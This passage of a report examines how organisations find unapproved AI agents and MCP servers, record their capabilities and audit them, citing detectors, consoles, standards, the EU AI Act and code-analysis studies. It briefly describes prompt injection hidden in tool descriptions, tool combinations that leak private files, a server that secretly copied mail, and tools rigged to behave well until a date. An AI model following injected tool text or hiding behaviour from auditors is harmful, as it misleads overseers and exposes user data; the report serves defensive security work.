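Here $A_t$ is the number of employees using an unapproved agent, and each of them creates $\rho$ items a month through it. The organisation retires a share $\delta$ of the items each month. A share $\phi$ of the items are agents, and each of these creates $\sigma$ more items a month. If $\sigma\phi$ is smaller than $\delta$, the total eventually levels off. If it is larger, the total grows exponentially, even if no more employees start using agents.

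Nobody has measured $\sigma$, and Canale and Soulis do not claim that any organisation is past the threshold. The model is still useful for what it implies about $\delta$, since a firm can deliberately retire only what it has found. The model also counts an item as retired when people stop using it, but an unused server whose token still works should not count as retired.

### Why network monitoring misses local servers

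Many companies look for unapproved software by watching which internet addresses their computers contact. This can reveal a remote MCP server, but a local server runs on the same machine as the host and can exchange messages with it without using the network. They pass text through standard input and output, channels the operating system provides to every program. According to the security vendor Obsidian Security, this leaves no port to scan, no hostname to look up and no traffic to a new domain.

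The clerk's mail server does use the network to send messages, but it contacts the same mail service as her ordinary mail program, so someone reading the network log would see a connection that the firm makes hundreds of times a day.

Remote servers are easier to find. Trent describes a Microsoft logging feature, still in preview, that recognises MCP traffic by its format and so detects private servers that no catalogue lists. The feature requires Microsoft's network software on each device, and usually the firm must also let that software decrypt the traffic.

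### What each discovery method sees and misses

| Method | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration files | Servers set up on a machine, whether or not they are running | Files the scanner does not open, and servers inside purchased products |
| Running processes | Agents and local servers at work now, including home-made ones | Programs that stop before the scan or run inside a virtual machine |
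| Identity and token logs | Registered agents, and permissions that users gave to applications | Servers that use an employee's own token and look like that employee |
| Gateways | Calls that pass through the gateway | Servers that agents reach directly |
| Network traffic | Remote servers, including uncatalogued ones | Local servers, and laptops outside the monitored network |
| Vendor consoles | Agents and servers that the vendor's products recognise | Everything else |

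Token logs can fail to show which requests came from a server. The boiler firm's file server, for example, uses the owner's token, so the file service may record the server's requests under his name. He could read the log and see only what looks like his own work.

Nightfall sells software that reads MCP configuration files on every managed device, which can reveal the clerk's mail server and whose machine it is on. Gateways offer more detail about each call, but only if the call is routed through them. Palo Alto Networks' *Secure AI Agents* promises better tracing of agents' activity "when all traffic is routed through" the product, but nothing would cause the clerk's host to route its traffic that way.

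Consoles also list agents and servers only under certain conditions, which are easy to overlook. Microsoft says that its security product Defender discovers "supported" local agents and MCP configurations on devices enrolled in the service, and that the console lists each agent's configured MCP servers "when detected". An empty field may therefore mean that the agent has no servers or that Defender did not find them.

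### 122 connections or five servers?

One of Trent's readers compared what three Microsoft consoles showed for his organisation. The Copilot connectors page showed 122 MCP connections, while the Security Dashboard for AI and Defender's applications page each showed 5 MCP servers. A fourth service, for discovering servers on the network, was still under development.

Trent explains that 122 and 5 can both be correct because they are counts of different things. The connectors page covers what is available or switched on for Copilot, even if almost nobody uses it. The other two pages cover the servers that Defender has already discovered and classified. The agreement between those two pages adds little confidence, since both depend on what Defender can detect.

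Neither number includes every server in the organisation. A server in one developer's configuration file might not appear on any of these pages, although Defender's separate view for local agents could reveal it. Trent recommends combining the connector list, Defender's findings, configuration files on devices and network logs. To avoid counting a server twice, he identifies remote servers by their address and local ones by their command and package or file path.

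This advice goes against the habit of trusting an item more when several sources confirm it. An operator who kept only the servers that appeared in every source would lose the local ones first. The combined list instead includes connectors that nobody has ever used, but an operator can check and remove those.

### Testing a detector on one laptop

Canale and Soulis built Agent Detector, an open-source program that looks for unapproved agents on Windows computers. It covers nine classes of software, from packaged products such as Claude Desktop to home-made scripts. MCP servers belong to a class for supporting infrastructure. Software in these classes can leave six kinds of evidence: its identity, running processes, network connections, installation records, configuration files and usage history.

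Agent products are much easier to find than scripts. On the test laptop, the coding agent Claude Code left evidence in all six places. A short Python script that behaved like an agent left only two signs: a command line it had opened and a connection to a model.

Operators can't identify agents just by looking for programs that connect to the internet and run commands, because many ordinary programs do both. Canale and Soulis call two programs "behavioural twins" if they behave the same way but differ in identity, meaning the names of the software and of the services it contacts. A detector that uses only behaviour must treat twins alike. If one is an agent and the other is a script that fetches software updates, the detector will either miss the agent or wrongly flag the script.

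Agent Detector therefore also checks identity by comparing connections with a catalogue of 184 entries for AI services and looking for traces of 39 known tools. It classifies a program as a probable agent if the program contacts a model and has also opened a command line. The detector is designed to run every hour. It shows the user a notice about the company's policy, which the user must acknowledge, but it does not read prompts or block anything.

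The researchers tested it on 12 artificial agents and 9 ordinary workloads, three of which behaved much like the agents. They ran each test five times and counted the agents and workloads that a detector flagged in most runs.

| Detector | Agents caught, of 12 | Ordinary workloads flagged, of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 |
| Any program with a secure web connection and a command line | 10 | 4 |
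| The same rule, limited to programs that run scripts | 9 | 4 |
| Names of known agent programs | 0 | 0 |

The perfect score is weak evidence of how well Agent Detector would perform across a company. The test included only 12 agents, so the 95% confidence interval for the share caught runs from 74% to 100%. Agent Detector caught two of the 12 in only three runs out of five, and in a second set of runs with administrator rights, it caught 11. Canale and Soulis had also corrected the program after earlier versions failed some of the same tests.

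The timing of a scan matters more than any of this. The scans began seconds after each agent started, when the evidence was fresh. When the researchers instead ran 40 scans at random moments on an agent that worked in short bursts, 15 of the scans (38%) caught it. If hourly scans each had an independent 38% chance of catching the agent, five scans would catch it at least once about 90% of the time.

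But this agent used Anthropic's service, which has its own range of internet addresses. Many AI services share addresses with unrelated websites, and for those the detector also needs to find a command line open at the same time. That happened in only 4 of the 40 scans, which would reduce the chance of detection over five scans to about 41%. The detector must also link the address to the AI service through Windows' temporary record of recently looked-up domain names. In a separate test, these records expired within five minutes, so an hourly scan would usually miss an agent that kept one connection open all day.

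The detector completely missed one agent that ran for five seconds, one that ran inside a Linux system on the Windows machine, and one that reached its model through an intermediary not listed in the catalogue.

The detector can also miss some MCP servers. The version tested reads configuration files in the user's profile, but developers can instead declare servers in a file inside a project folder. The detector could still notice such a server while it was running, as it did with a standard file server in every run, but it would not find the declaration between uses. Project files deserve particular attention because a colleague who copies the project may receive the declaration too.

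The catalogue needs constant upkeep. An earlier version reported leftovers from a GitHub Copilot program that was not installed, because another Copilot product had started using the same folder. Canale and Soulis tested the detector on one laptop, so they could not measure how many unapproved agents exist across a company or how often the detector raises false alarms. They propose a trial across a company's computers to measure both.

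### Why a public directory is no substitute

An operator who consults public directories of MCP servers instead of doing this searching may find many invalid entries. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, collected 17,630 entries from six directories over 14 days. After removing placeholders, inactive copies and projects without working code, they analysed 8,401 valid projects, made up of 8,060 servers and 341 clients. Their introduction gives the total as 8,656, but on either count more than half of the entries were invalid.

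The share of server records that passed the check also differed between directories, at 43.4% for MCP.so and 26.4% for MCP Market. No directory covered every project, and only 6.9% of projects appeared in four or more directories. Many of the valid entries were neglected, with 21.9% of the servers going more than a year without an update.

Even a complete and tidy directory would not show an owner which servers his staff have installed. It would list a mail server but not record that his clerk installed it in spring, and it would omit servers that companies write for their own use. Once he has found a server, he can use the directory to look up who publishes it.

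### How common are unapproved agents and servers?

Most of the figures come from companies that sell AI products, security software or advice. *Shadow MCP*, by nate, reports the survey by Gravitee, which sells software for managing agents. Canale and Soulis relay the last four results below.

| Publisher | Sample | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reco | Data from its security platform at large companies | AI tools without IT oversight | 80% |
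| Gravitee | 750 technology leaders in the US and UK | Agents that nobody actively monitors or secures | 47% |
| Snyk | Nearly 10,000 developer environments | Developers with at least one MCP server | 50.8% |
| Microsoft and LinkedIn | 31,000 people, 2024 | AI users who bring their own AI tools to work | 78% |
| KPMG and the University of Melbourne | 48,000 people, 2025 | Employees who admit using AI against company policy | 44% |
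| IBM | Organisations that had suffered a data breach, 2025 | Those reporting a breach that involved unapproved AI | One in five |

None of these figures measures the share of MCP servers missing from a company's inventory. Reco counts AI tools of all kinds, and the Microsoft and KPMG surveys include people who paste text into a chatbot. Snyk's figure is the closest, but a developer with an MCP server may have permission to use it. Snyk also estimates that security teams see roughly a third of their organisation's AI use. It based this estimate on customers of its own discovery product, who may have bought the product because they already suspected gaps.

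Gravitee's 47% refers to roughly 3 million agents that the surveyed firms had supposedly deployed, which would be 4,000 per respondent. Gravitee may have scaled up its survey answers to a larger group of companies, but nate does not explain the calculation or give the wording of the question. A firm can also know about an agent and neglect it, so "not actively monitored or secured" does not mean "unknown".

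Reco estimates that small and medium-sized businesses have 414 unapproved AI tools per 1,000 employees, which would mean about 12 at the boiler firm. But Muncaster says Reco's platform data comes from large enterprises, so it is unclear how Reco arrived at a figure for smaller businesses.

Surveys can also miss servers because managers can't report ones they have never heard of, and employees who know about them may prefer not to say so. In the KPMG study, 61% of employees said they had avoided revealing their use of AI. These figures are good evidence that unapproved use is common, but they are too weak to estimate how many servers an operator should expect.

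### Should the list come first?

Trent wants organisations to build an inventory before they check individual servers. Otherwise, he warns, they will assess the five that Defender knows about and miss those on developers' machines. Canale and Soulis also want companies to learn how people use agents before restricting them. They argue that if a company blocks agents first, staff will move to personal devices or websites and the company will see even less.

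Others think that lists go out of date too quickly to offer much protection. The clerk could add another server the day after the owner finishes a perfect inventory. Portnox's chief executive, Denny LeCompte, says in Help Net Security's *Portnox detects and removes unauthorized AI applications from managed devices* (2026) that AI is moving too fast for security teams to rely on visibility alone. *MCP Registry vs. MCP Gateway* (Doerrfeld, 2026), also published by Zuplo, makes a similar case for gateways. A typical registry is a static catalogue, whereas a gateway can check permissions when an agent calls a tool.

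Commercial interests shape much of this dispute. Nightfall sells an inventory of devices, Zuplo sells gateways, and Portnox sells software that restricts or removes applications. Vendors' criticisms of one another's methods can still be right. Backslash Security's *MCP Security*, for instance, objects that gateways monitor network traffic but not what runs on an employee's computer. This is true of the clerk's local server.

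A gateway can check only the calls that pass through it. *An MCP Server Registry Built Into Your Gateway* (nate, 2026) explains that Zuplo can generate its registry from the gateway's live routes. The registry stays current without anyone maintaining it, but it covers only what is behind the gateway. Somebody has to find the clerk's mail server and change her configuration before the gateway can control it.

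A company can instead block any server it has not approved from running on its computers. This needs only a list of approved servers, which is shorter and easier to keep current than a list of everything in use. It would have stopped the clerk even though the owner did not know what she was doing. But many local servers run as scripts inside ordinary programs such as Python. A company that lets its developers run Python may be allowing every server written in it, unless it also controls which scripts and packages they can use.

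Portnox's product can enforce a company's rules only on the applications it detects. It recognises named applications such as ChatGPT, Claude and Cursor, compares them with the rules, and then restricts the device or removes the application. This is faster than waiting for someone to read a report. However, the product checks each application rather than each tool call, so approving Claude would not determine which servers Claude may use.

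A firm of thirty can begin without buying any of these products. The owner can ask his staff which servers they have added, look at the server list in each copy of the host, and check which applications have access to the firm's mail and files. He will get better answers if he makes clear that he isn't looking for someone to punish. He should still check the machines himself, including project folders, because a clerk may have forgotten a server she tried once and never removed. He should record more than each server's name, because the name alone would not show what its tools can do.

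## What should a record of an agent's capabilities contain?

A capability record is a document, kept up to date, that states what an agent is connected to, what it can do and who is responsible for it. It needs to cover each of the six things an operator may not know. An inventory listing only the names of the boiler firm's three servers would not show the owner that deletion is now permanent or that his token opens the payroll folder.

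| What the operator may not know | What to record |
|---|---|
| Which servers the agent uses | Server, version, address or start command, and the machines it is set up on |
| Which tools they offer | The full tool list, fetched with the agent's own login |
| What each tool really does | Effects that somebody has observed or found in the code |
| What the credentials open | Account, permitted operations, expiry date and the data within reach |
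| What the tools can do together | Harmful combinations across all connected servers |
| What has changed since approval | Date of the last check, its grounds and the events that call for a new one |

The record also needs the name of a person who answers for each server, or nobody will act when something changes.

How a capability was checked matters as much as when. "Checked in March" could mean that somebody tested the delete tool or only read its description. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), a company reviews a purchasing agent's permissions only when it first deploys the agent. Other agents come to rely on it, and an attacker who takes over one minor tool can then approve payments. By then the company's review is out of date, even if it was sound at the time.

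An agent can have capabilities that come from combining servers, so a record needs one page for the agent as well as an entry for each server. When the clerk added the mail server, someone reading only the file server's entry would have had no reason to change it.

### The entry for the file server

This is what the owner might write about the file server after an afternoon's work.

| Field | Entry | Who supplies it |
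|---|---|---|
| Server and version | The vendor's file server, version 3.1 | Server |
| Connection | Remote, at the vendor's web address; set up on four office computers | Operator |
| Tools | Eight: five read files, and one each creates, moves and deletes them; full list saved 12 October | Server |
| Observed effects | Deletion is permanent (a deleted test file did not appear in the bin). Other tools: not tested | Operator |
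| Credential | Token from the owner's account; can read, write and delete; no expiry date | Operator |
| Data reached | Manuals, price lists, payroll, supplier contracts and anything people share with the owner later | Operator |
| Combinations | Private files can leave through the mail server's two sending tools; text in a ticket could lead to a deletion | Operator |
| Person responsible | The firm's owner | Operator |
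| Last check | 12 October. Grounds: one test deletion, the token's settings page and the saved tool list. Code not available | Operator |
| Next check | When the version, tools, token or connected servers change, and in January at the latest | Operator |

The server supplies two of the ten fields, and the owner has to accept both without verification. Because the vendor could change the code and leave the version number at 3.1, the last row includes a calendar date as well as a list of events. The record can also include the vendor's descriptions and annotations, as long as the owner marks them as the vendor's claims.

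"Not tested" is a useful entry in the record. A blank in the row for observed effects could mean that the tool has no side effects or that nobody checked, and a reader in a hurry will assume it has none.

Some of these entries give the owner a reason to change the agent's access. If he connected a server for its repair manuals and has since written "payroll" next to it, the obvious step is to replace the token with one that opens only the manuals. He would then have to update three rows of the record.

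### What the existing formats leave out

Several standard formats already describe servers or agents, and an operator could reasonably hope to copy a record from one of them.

The official MCP Registry, a public catalogue of servers, opened as a preview in September 2025. Each entry is a file called `server.json` that lists the server's name, description, version and download location or URL. The file can also state that the server needs a token, but the access a token gives depends on whose account it comes from. To publish under a name, a developer must show control of the matching GitHub account or web domain. A stranger therefore could not publish a package under Postmark's domain, though an operator still has to notice which domain the name contains.

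An MCP server card is a similar file that a server publishes at its own web address so that software can learn about the server before connecting. The Model Context Protocol project's charter for the working group asks for a format close to a subset of `server.json`. Lumar, a company that checks whether websites are ready for agents, includes a sample card with a name, description, version and address in its documentation, *MCP server card*. *MCP Server Cards* (Tiwari, 2026) explains that the card deliberately leaves out the tools because a server's tools can change and clients fetch them with `tools/list` anyway. This is sensible for software that is about to connect, but it means the operator can't use the card to check the list of tools the agent receives.

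Server cards are very new. Their proposal became final on 6 October 2026, and the extension entered its Beta stage on 27 October. Lumar describes adoption as early pilots that nobody has independently measured. Under Model Context Protocol's *MCP Extensions*, Beta extensions can still have breaking changes, and developers have to switch on any extension themselves. To become Stable, an extension needs two independent implementations that work together, one on the client side and one on the server side.

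Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol that Google introduced in April 2025 for passing tasks between agents. An agent publishes a card with its name, provider, address, login methods and "skills", the kinds of task it offers to do. The boiler firm's card might list one skill, answering customers' questions about repairs. Other agents need no more than that, but the card would not show whether the agent can get into payroll. An operator could also mistake the login methods, which describe how a caller gets into the agent, for a list of what the agent can get into. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, found that six of 30 prominent agents supported A2A at the end of 2025, all of them business platforms.

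A software bill of materials lists the components of a program, so a company can quickly find which of its products contain a flawed library. Versions for AI, which also list models and datasets, are still being developed, and the G7 countries' cybersecurity working group has published a shared vision for them. CycloneDX, a common format, can also record which services a product uses and what kinds of data go in and out. But a bill of materials that includes both the file server and the mail server still doesn't show that the model can move a price list from one to the other.

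| Field | Registry entry | Server card | A2A agent card | AI bill of materials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name and version | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tools | No | No | Skills only | Components, not each tool |
| Observed effects | No | No | No | No |
| Credential scope | Names the token, not its reach | No | Callers' login only | No |
| Data reached | No | No | No | In some formats |
| Combinations | No | No | No | Which component needs which |
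| Person responsible at the operator | No | No | No | No |
| Grounds of last check | No | No | No | No |

The registry entry and the server card each describe one server. The A2A card describes a whole agent, but as a service for others to call. A bill of materials comes closest to the capability record because it can cover everything in a product, but it only lists parts. The owner could use documents in these formats to fill in the first row or two of his table.

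### What developers disclose about their agents

An operator who buys a finished agent also depends on what its developer publishes. Staufer and colleagues collected public information on 30 agents as of 31 December 2025, including Claude Code, ChatGPT Agent and Microsoft Copilot Studio. They chose agents that could handle general tasks with limited supervision and had either wide public interest or a major company behind them. Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields per agent, and a second person reviewed each entry. The team read documents and tried demos but did not test how the agents behaved.

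No information was found for 227 of the 1,350 entries. The gaps were concentrated in eight safety fields, such as sandboxing, outside testing and known incidents, where 135 of 240 entries (56%) were empty. Of the other 1,110 entries, 92 (about 8%) were empty, and developers readily disclose what a product is for and what it costs.

Developers had disclosed no results from their own safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents, and there was no information about third-party testing for 23. Four agents had a system card (a developer's report on a system's risks and tests) that covered the agent and not just its underlying model. According to the AI Agent Index website, 13 of the agents had frontier levels of autonomy, and of those 13, only the same four had published safety evaluations of the agent.

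A missing entry does not prove that a developer did no testing, and a vendor may share its results privately with large customers. But Staufer and colleagues gave every company four weeks to correct its entries, and only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. The sample favours big companies and popular products, so the counts are a poor guide to what a small vendor would publish.

Business platforms, which companies connect to their customer records and internal databases, had the most gaps, with 66% of their safety entries empty, compared with 44% for chat products. The platforms for building agents usually offered safeguards as optional modules that the customer had to choose and switch on.

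Better disclosure would help with the agent as sold. However, 20 of the 30 agents support MCP, so customers can add tools that the developer has never seen and could not have listed in a system card, such as the clerk's mail server.

### What security agencies recommend

The NSA asks organisations to keep an inventory of all the MCP agents and tools they have deployed, with versions, patch history and known security concerns, so that a firm that learns of a flaw can see at once whether it is affected. The agency also wants a log of every tool call, with the exact inputs and the identities involved. This log would help fill in the row for observed effects, although it may not show what the server did.

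Six agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain produced the *Careful adoption* guidance, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency announced on 1 May (CISA, 2026). The guidance recommends a trusted registry of third-party components and a regularly verified list of approved tools and versions. It also recommends giving each agent its own identity in a registry that the organisation periodically compares with the agents actually running.

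An appendix goes further and tells organisations to use only components that the owner "fully understands", including the external effects and processes they may trigger. Taken literally, this would rule out most closed remote services, as well as the boiler firm's file server, because nobody at the firm can read its code. The guidance also warns that agents may chain tools in sequences nobody anticipated, so even an owner who understood every component would not fully understand the agent. A more workable reading is that the owner should write down what he does not understand and decide whether to accept that risk. The agencies also advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which reduces the risk he has to accept.

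The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners consider it insufficient to analyze components one at a time. They recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a safety engineering method that looks for hazards in how the parts of a system interact. Their advice supports including a field for combinations of components in the record. The NSA's inventory has no such field.

Neither document binds a private firm. The joint guidance describes itself as general material and not legal advice. The NSA wrote its note as part of its work for US national security systems, the military and defence contractors, and allows others to share it. A large customer could still require a firm to follow either document by contract.

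### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act is binding law, but its main documentation duties cover only high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit. Article 13 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to supply instructions for use that describe the system's purpose, capabilities and limits, foreseeable risks, and the arrangements for human oversight.

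Article 26 covers deployers, meaning organisations that use such a system in their work. They must follow the instructions, give competent people the authority to oversee the system, monitor how it operates, and retain the logs they control for at least six months.

These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules, such as lifts.

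An agent that answers questions about boilers is probably not high-risk, so the firm would have no duty under either article even in 2028. If the owner used the same agent to rank job applicants, it would probably be high-risk. He might also legally become the provider, because Article 25 transfers the provider's duties to anyone who changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. He would then have to write the instructions himself, which would require most of the capability record.

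Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its tools and components. The agreement must specify the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. This could force the vendor of a closed file server to answer questions about its code. But the rule exempts suppliers who publish free and open-source tools, including many MCP servers. The operator can at least read the code of those tools if he has someone with the skills to do it.

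### Would anyone keep the record up to date?

An owner may fill in the table once and never open it again, leaving it out of date. The studies of tool descriptions found that developers often let their own documentation fall behind their code, even though they know the code far better than an operator does. The AI Agent Index has the same problem, since its entries were already six months old when the paper appeared at a conference in June 2026.

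An outdated record can also do harm. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that when lists of permitted actions are incomplete or out of date, agents may get more access than anyone intended. At the boiler firm, a record from March would show that staff can restore deleted files, and a clerk who relied on it might approve a deletion she would otherwise have questioned.

Direct evidence that capability records change decisions is hard to find. The agencies give reasons for keeping inventories but no measurements of how well they work. The postmark-mcp case suggests that an accurate record could have shortened the leak, though it would not have prevented it. Version 1.0.16 copied messages to an outside address, and a firm with such a record could have checked within minutes whether it ran that version, instead of searching every computer.

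People probably maintain a record longer when something stops working without it. The joint guidance recommends refusing access to any agent or key missing from the trusted registry, so an employee has to register a new agent before it will work. This keeps the list of agents complete, but it does not make anyone update the row on observed effects.

Another approach is to make the record part of the software. *DADL* (Dunkel, 2026), a paper by a developer at a German cloud company, proposes a file format that lists every web request a set of tools can make to a service. A shared program reads the file and carries out the requests, so there is no separate server code that could change and leave the file out of date. A reviewer can read the file to find every address the tools can reach. The format could suit many existing servers, since a study that Dunkel cites found that 92% of the tools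 on 116 official MCP servers were thin wrappers around web services of this kind.

Reading such a file can still be a lot of work. The one for GitHub has 200 tools and 2,700 lines. Some files also contain short programs that combine several requests, and Dunkel has these flagged for extra review. Each tool can carry a label such as "read" or "dangerous", but the file's author assigns it and could be wrong. The file also cannot show what the service does after receiving a request, such as cancelling an engineer's visit.

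The operator does most of the work of compiling a capability record, and has to establish eight of the ten fields in the file server's entry. Some of this work is wasteful, because each firm that uses the file server has to discover separately that deletion is permanent, when the vendor could have told them all in one sentence. Vendors have little reason to volunteer this information unless customers ask or the law requires it. But no vendor can fill in the fields on the token, the data it reaches or the other servers connected to the agent, because these differ from firm to firm.

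A firm of thirty people can limit the work by writing full entries only for servers that can reach private data, send messages, spend money or delete things. For a server that fetches the weather, a name, a version and a responsible person may be enough, if somebody has checked that the server can do nothing else.

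## How well can audits find what a server really does?

The boiler firm's owner carried out a small audit when he deleted a test file and found that it had not gone to the bin. The audit answered one question about one of the file server's eight tools, and the other seven are still marked "not tested" in his record. Auditors have four main ways to fill in more of that record.

| Method | What it needs | What it cannot see |
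|---|---|---|
| Searching the code automatically | The code, in a language the program can read | What happens on other computers |
| Running the server in a sandbox | A copy that starts, with logins and test data | Anything the test calls do not trigger |
| Tracing data through the code | The code, and a list of dangerous operations | Harm that does not depend on outside data |
| Inferring risks from descriptions | Only the tool list | Whatever the descriptions leave out |

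### Searching the code for risky commands

The simplest auditing programs search the code for telltale text. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, March 2026) presents one called mcp-sec-audit, which uses a set of keywords and patterns. If it finds `subprocess.run`, a Python command that starts another program, it reports that the server can execute commands, and if the code opens a file for writing, it reports that the server can write files. It searches the tool descriptions in the same way, adds up the matches into a risk score out of 100, and suggests general precautions such as read-only folders. It audited a test tool in less than two seconds without starting it.

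The program's developers tested it on nine deliberately vulnerable servers. The code search flagged both servers written in Python and none of the seven written in JavaScript. It could not have flagged those seven, because it reads only Python and the files that describe tools. The result therefore shows the limits of this program's language support, not of code reading in general. But the published results give the seven servers a score of 0.0, which an operator could easily take to mean "safe" even though the program did not read their code.

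A larger test used 491 samples from MCPTox, a collection of attacks that hide instructions for the model in tool descriptions. The program detected at least one capability in 367 of them, or 74.7%. The paper also reports a 100% detection rate, but this excludes the other 124 samples, which had no explicit capability indicators. Since the program works by looking for indicators, the 100% rate shows little more than that it recognises what is on its list. The excluded samples are the most likely to reveal capabilities that the program misses, and an operator wants to know how often that happens.

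Scanners for AI model files have the same problem. *Beyond F1* (2026) reports that one scanner, ModelScan, was right about all 67 groups of files it reached a verdict on, but it reached no verdict on another 68.

Huang, Huang and Milani Fard suggest that a company could have its build system reject any server the program rates "critical", but this rule would have rejected nothing in their tests. The program rated 92.3% of the MCPTox samples low risk and the rest medium, and it rated none of the nine vulnerable servers above "high".

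### Running the server and recording its effects

The same toolkit can also run a server inside a container, a closed-off compartment on a Linux machine. A second program then connects as a client, requests the tool list and calls the tools with awkward inputs, such as a file path that leads out of the permitted folder. Meanwhile, a monitor records the server's requests to the operating system, including which files it opens, which programs it starts and which addresses it contacts. This works whatever language the developer used, and these runs flagged all nine servers.

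That result is weaker than it sounds. Five of the JavaScript servers received the same score, 60.7, although their flaws ranged from outdated software packages to a misleading name. The monitor may have responded to something these servers have in common, such as the way they start, rather than to their flaws. The collection contained no harmless servers, so nobody can tell whether a harmless JavaScript server would also have scored 60.7.

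Many servers cannot be tested because they will not run. *MCP-SandboxScan* (Tan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tried to run 91 popular projects and completed a basic scan of 35. Most of the others would not build or start. The share of servers that started also varied by programming language in *My Credentials, Please* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026). It was 86.3% for Python but only 11.9% for Rust. Sandbox results therefore describe the servers that are easy to run.

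Tan and colleagues planted distinctive strings in files, settings and tool inputs, then searched the servers' replies for them. In a deeper second pass over 33 projects, planted strings came back from 12. A returned string proves that data travelled from one place to another, but not that anything was wrong. One server, for example, had only repeated an invalid project name in an error message. To avoid doing damage, their program skipped tools whose names or descriptions suggested that they delete, write, install or run things, so it would have skipped the boiler firm's delete tool, the one the owner most needed to test.

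Comparing descriptions with behaviour is more useful to an operator. In 14 of the 33 projects, the descriptions suggested network access, but the run showed none. In four, the server tried to use the network although its description didn't suggest it would. Those four may have undeclared side effects, or the program may have misread their descriptions.

Testing one tool at a time can also miss effects that arise only when two are used together. Huang, Tang and colleagues examined Anthropic's MCP server for Git, a system that tracks changes to code. Its `git_add` tool could copy in a file from outside the project folder, and its reply didn't show the file's contents. A second tool, which displays pending changes, then revealed them. The researchers confirmed the leak with a planted fake password, and checked that a sandbox limited to the project folder would block the leak but allow normal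 use. A later version of the server fixed the flaw.

### Why a sandbox can miss the cancelled visit

Suppose the code of the boiler firm's `close_ticket` tool looks like this:

```python
def close_ticket(ticket_id):
    tickets.set_status(ticket_id, "resolved")
    visit = calendar.find_visit(ticket_id)
    if visit and visit.date >= today():
        calendar.cancel(visit)
```

An auditor creates a ticket in a test copy of the system, calls the tool and sees the status change to "resolved". Nothing else happens, so the audit reports no side effects. It misses that the tool also cancels any upcoming engineer's visit attached to the ticket. To trigger the cancellation, the auditor would have needed a ticket with an upcoming visit, so a copy of last year's data would not have worked. The test account would also have needed access to the calendar, or the tool would have found no visit to cancel.

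More testing helps, but slowly. If one ticket in 20 has a visit still due, an auditor who closes ten tickets chosen at random has a 60% chance of never seeing a cancellation. The auditor would have to close 59 tickets to bring that chance below 5%. Nobody wrote these conditions to fool an auditor, but a dishonest developer could, for example by making a tool behave well until a certain date or for every account except one.

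An auditor who read the five lines would see the cancellation at once, unless the vendor's own computers carried it out. In that case, only a test with the right ticket would reveal it.

### Tracing data from inputs to outputs

A search for risky commands can show that a server runs commands but not who controls them. Data-flow tracing is meant to show who does. *Unsafe by Flow* (Hou, Zhao and Wang, May 2026) introduces MCP-BiFlow, a program that traces data flow in MCP servers without running them.

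The audit first finds the code that handles each tool, which is hard because developers connect tools to code in many ways. It then marks where outside data enters, such as the inputs of a call or the text of a downloaded web page. It also marks where that data could matter, such as a command, a file operation or the reply to the model. Next it follows each value from function to function. Finally, it checks whether anything along the way makes the value harmless, and uses a language model to decide when the answer is unclear.

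One server it examined lets an agent view and edit text files. The "view" operation takes a path. If the path leads to a folder, the server inserts the path into a system command that lists the folder's contents. The code checks that the path starts from the top of the disk, but not whether it contains characters that would start a second command. Someone who can influence the path can therefore run commands on the user's machine through a tool that appears only to display files.

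The data a server fetches can also be dangerous. Another server fetches reports about software flaws from a website and executes part of the response as code, so a malicious response could do harm even if nobody sends the server a hostile request.

Hou and colleagues compared MCP-BiFlow with four other programs on 32 vulnerabilities that public sources had already confirmed.

| Program | Cases found, of 32 |
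|---|---|
| MCP-BiFlow | 30 |
| MCPScan | 11 |
| Snyk Code | 10 |
| Semgrep | 8 |
| CodeQL | 1 |

CodeQL and Semgrep are general-purpose programs, and they scored low mainly because they do not recognise where an MCP tool begins. In a separate test, switching off the part of MCP-BiFlow that locates tools removed about a third of its confirmed findings. MCPScan was built for MCP, but at least six of the cases counted against it lie outside what it covers. The comparison measures only recall, the share of real cases that a program finds. All 32 cases were vulnerable, so a program that flagged every server would have scored 32.

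The researchers then collected 63,639 project repositories from three public directories and kept 15,452 that appeared to be working servers in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript. MCP-BiFlow produced 549 groups of warnings across 424 servers. After manual review, the researchers confirmed 118 vulnerable paths in 87 servers, and 111 of those paths let an outsider run code.

The reviewers kept only cases strong enough to report to the developers, so some of the other 431 groups of warnings may also have pointed to real problems. The remaining 15,365 servers may not all be safe either. The operator can still expect to spend time checking warnings, because about one group in five passed the review, and the reviewers were specialists.

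The method assumes that the server's developer is honest. It would probably miss the blind-copy line in postmark-mcp, since the address was written into the code rather than supplied by an outsider. It would probably also miss the cancelled visit, because no one lists a ticket number reaching a calendar as a danger.

Running the server can rule out false alarms. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) combines data-flow tracing with a test run that must confirm each suspected flaw. It raised no false alarms on a set of harmless servers, but it missed kinds of flaw it had no rules for.

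### Inferring risks when the code is closed

None of this helps with closed servers such as the boiler firm's file server, and they are common. In *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that 3,007 of the 18,770 servers in the official MCP Registry (16.0%) offered neither a package nor a link to their code. In September they published MCPSEC, a program that uses only tool names, descriptions and input lists.

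MCPSEC looks only for prompt injection through outside text. A language model reads the tool list and infers how the tools probably work, including parts that the descriptions don't mention. For example, if a tool returns comments from a website, text written by strangers must reach the agent's model. The program then assesses whether an outsider could write that text, whether it would arrive intact, whether it could carry an instruction and whether anything would filter it. For each suspect tool, it writes a short attack scenario that someone with more access can check later. The average cost was $1.65 per server.

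The test covered 177 tools from 20 widely used servers, and MCPSEC flagged 143 of the tools. The researchers chose servers with public code so that they could check the program's guesses against successively stronger evidence, but they hid the code from the program.

| Evidence | Result for the 143 flagged tools |
|---|---|
| Descriptions only | 122 scenarios plausible |
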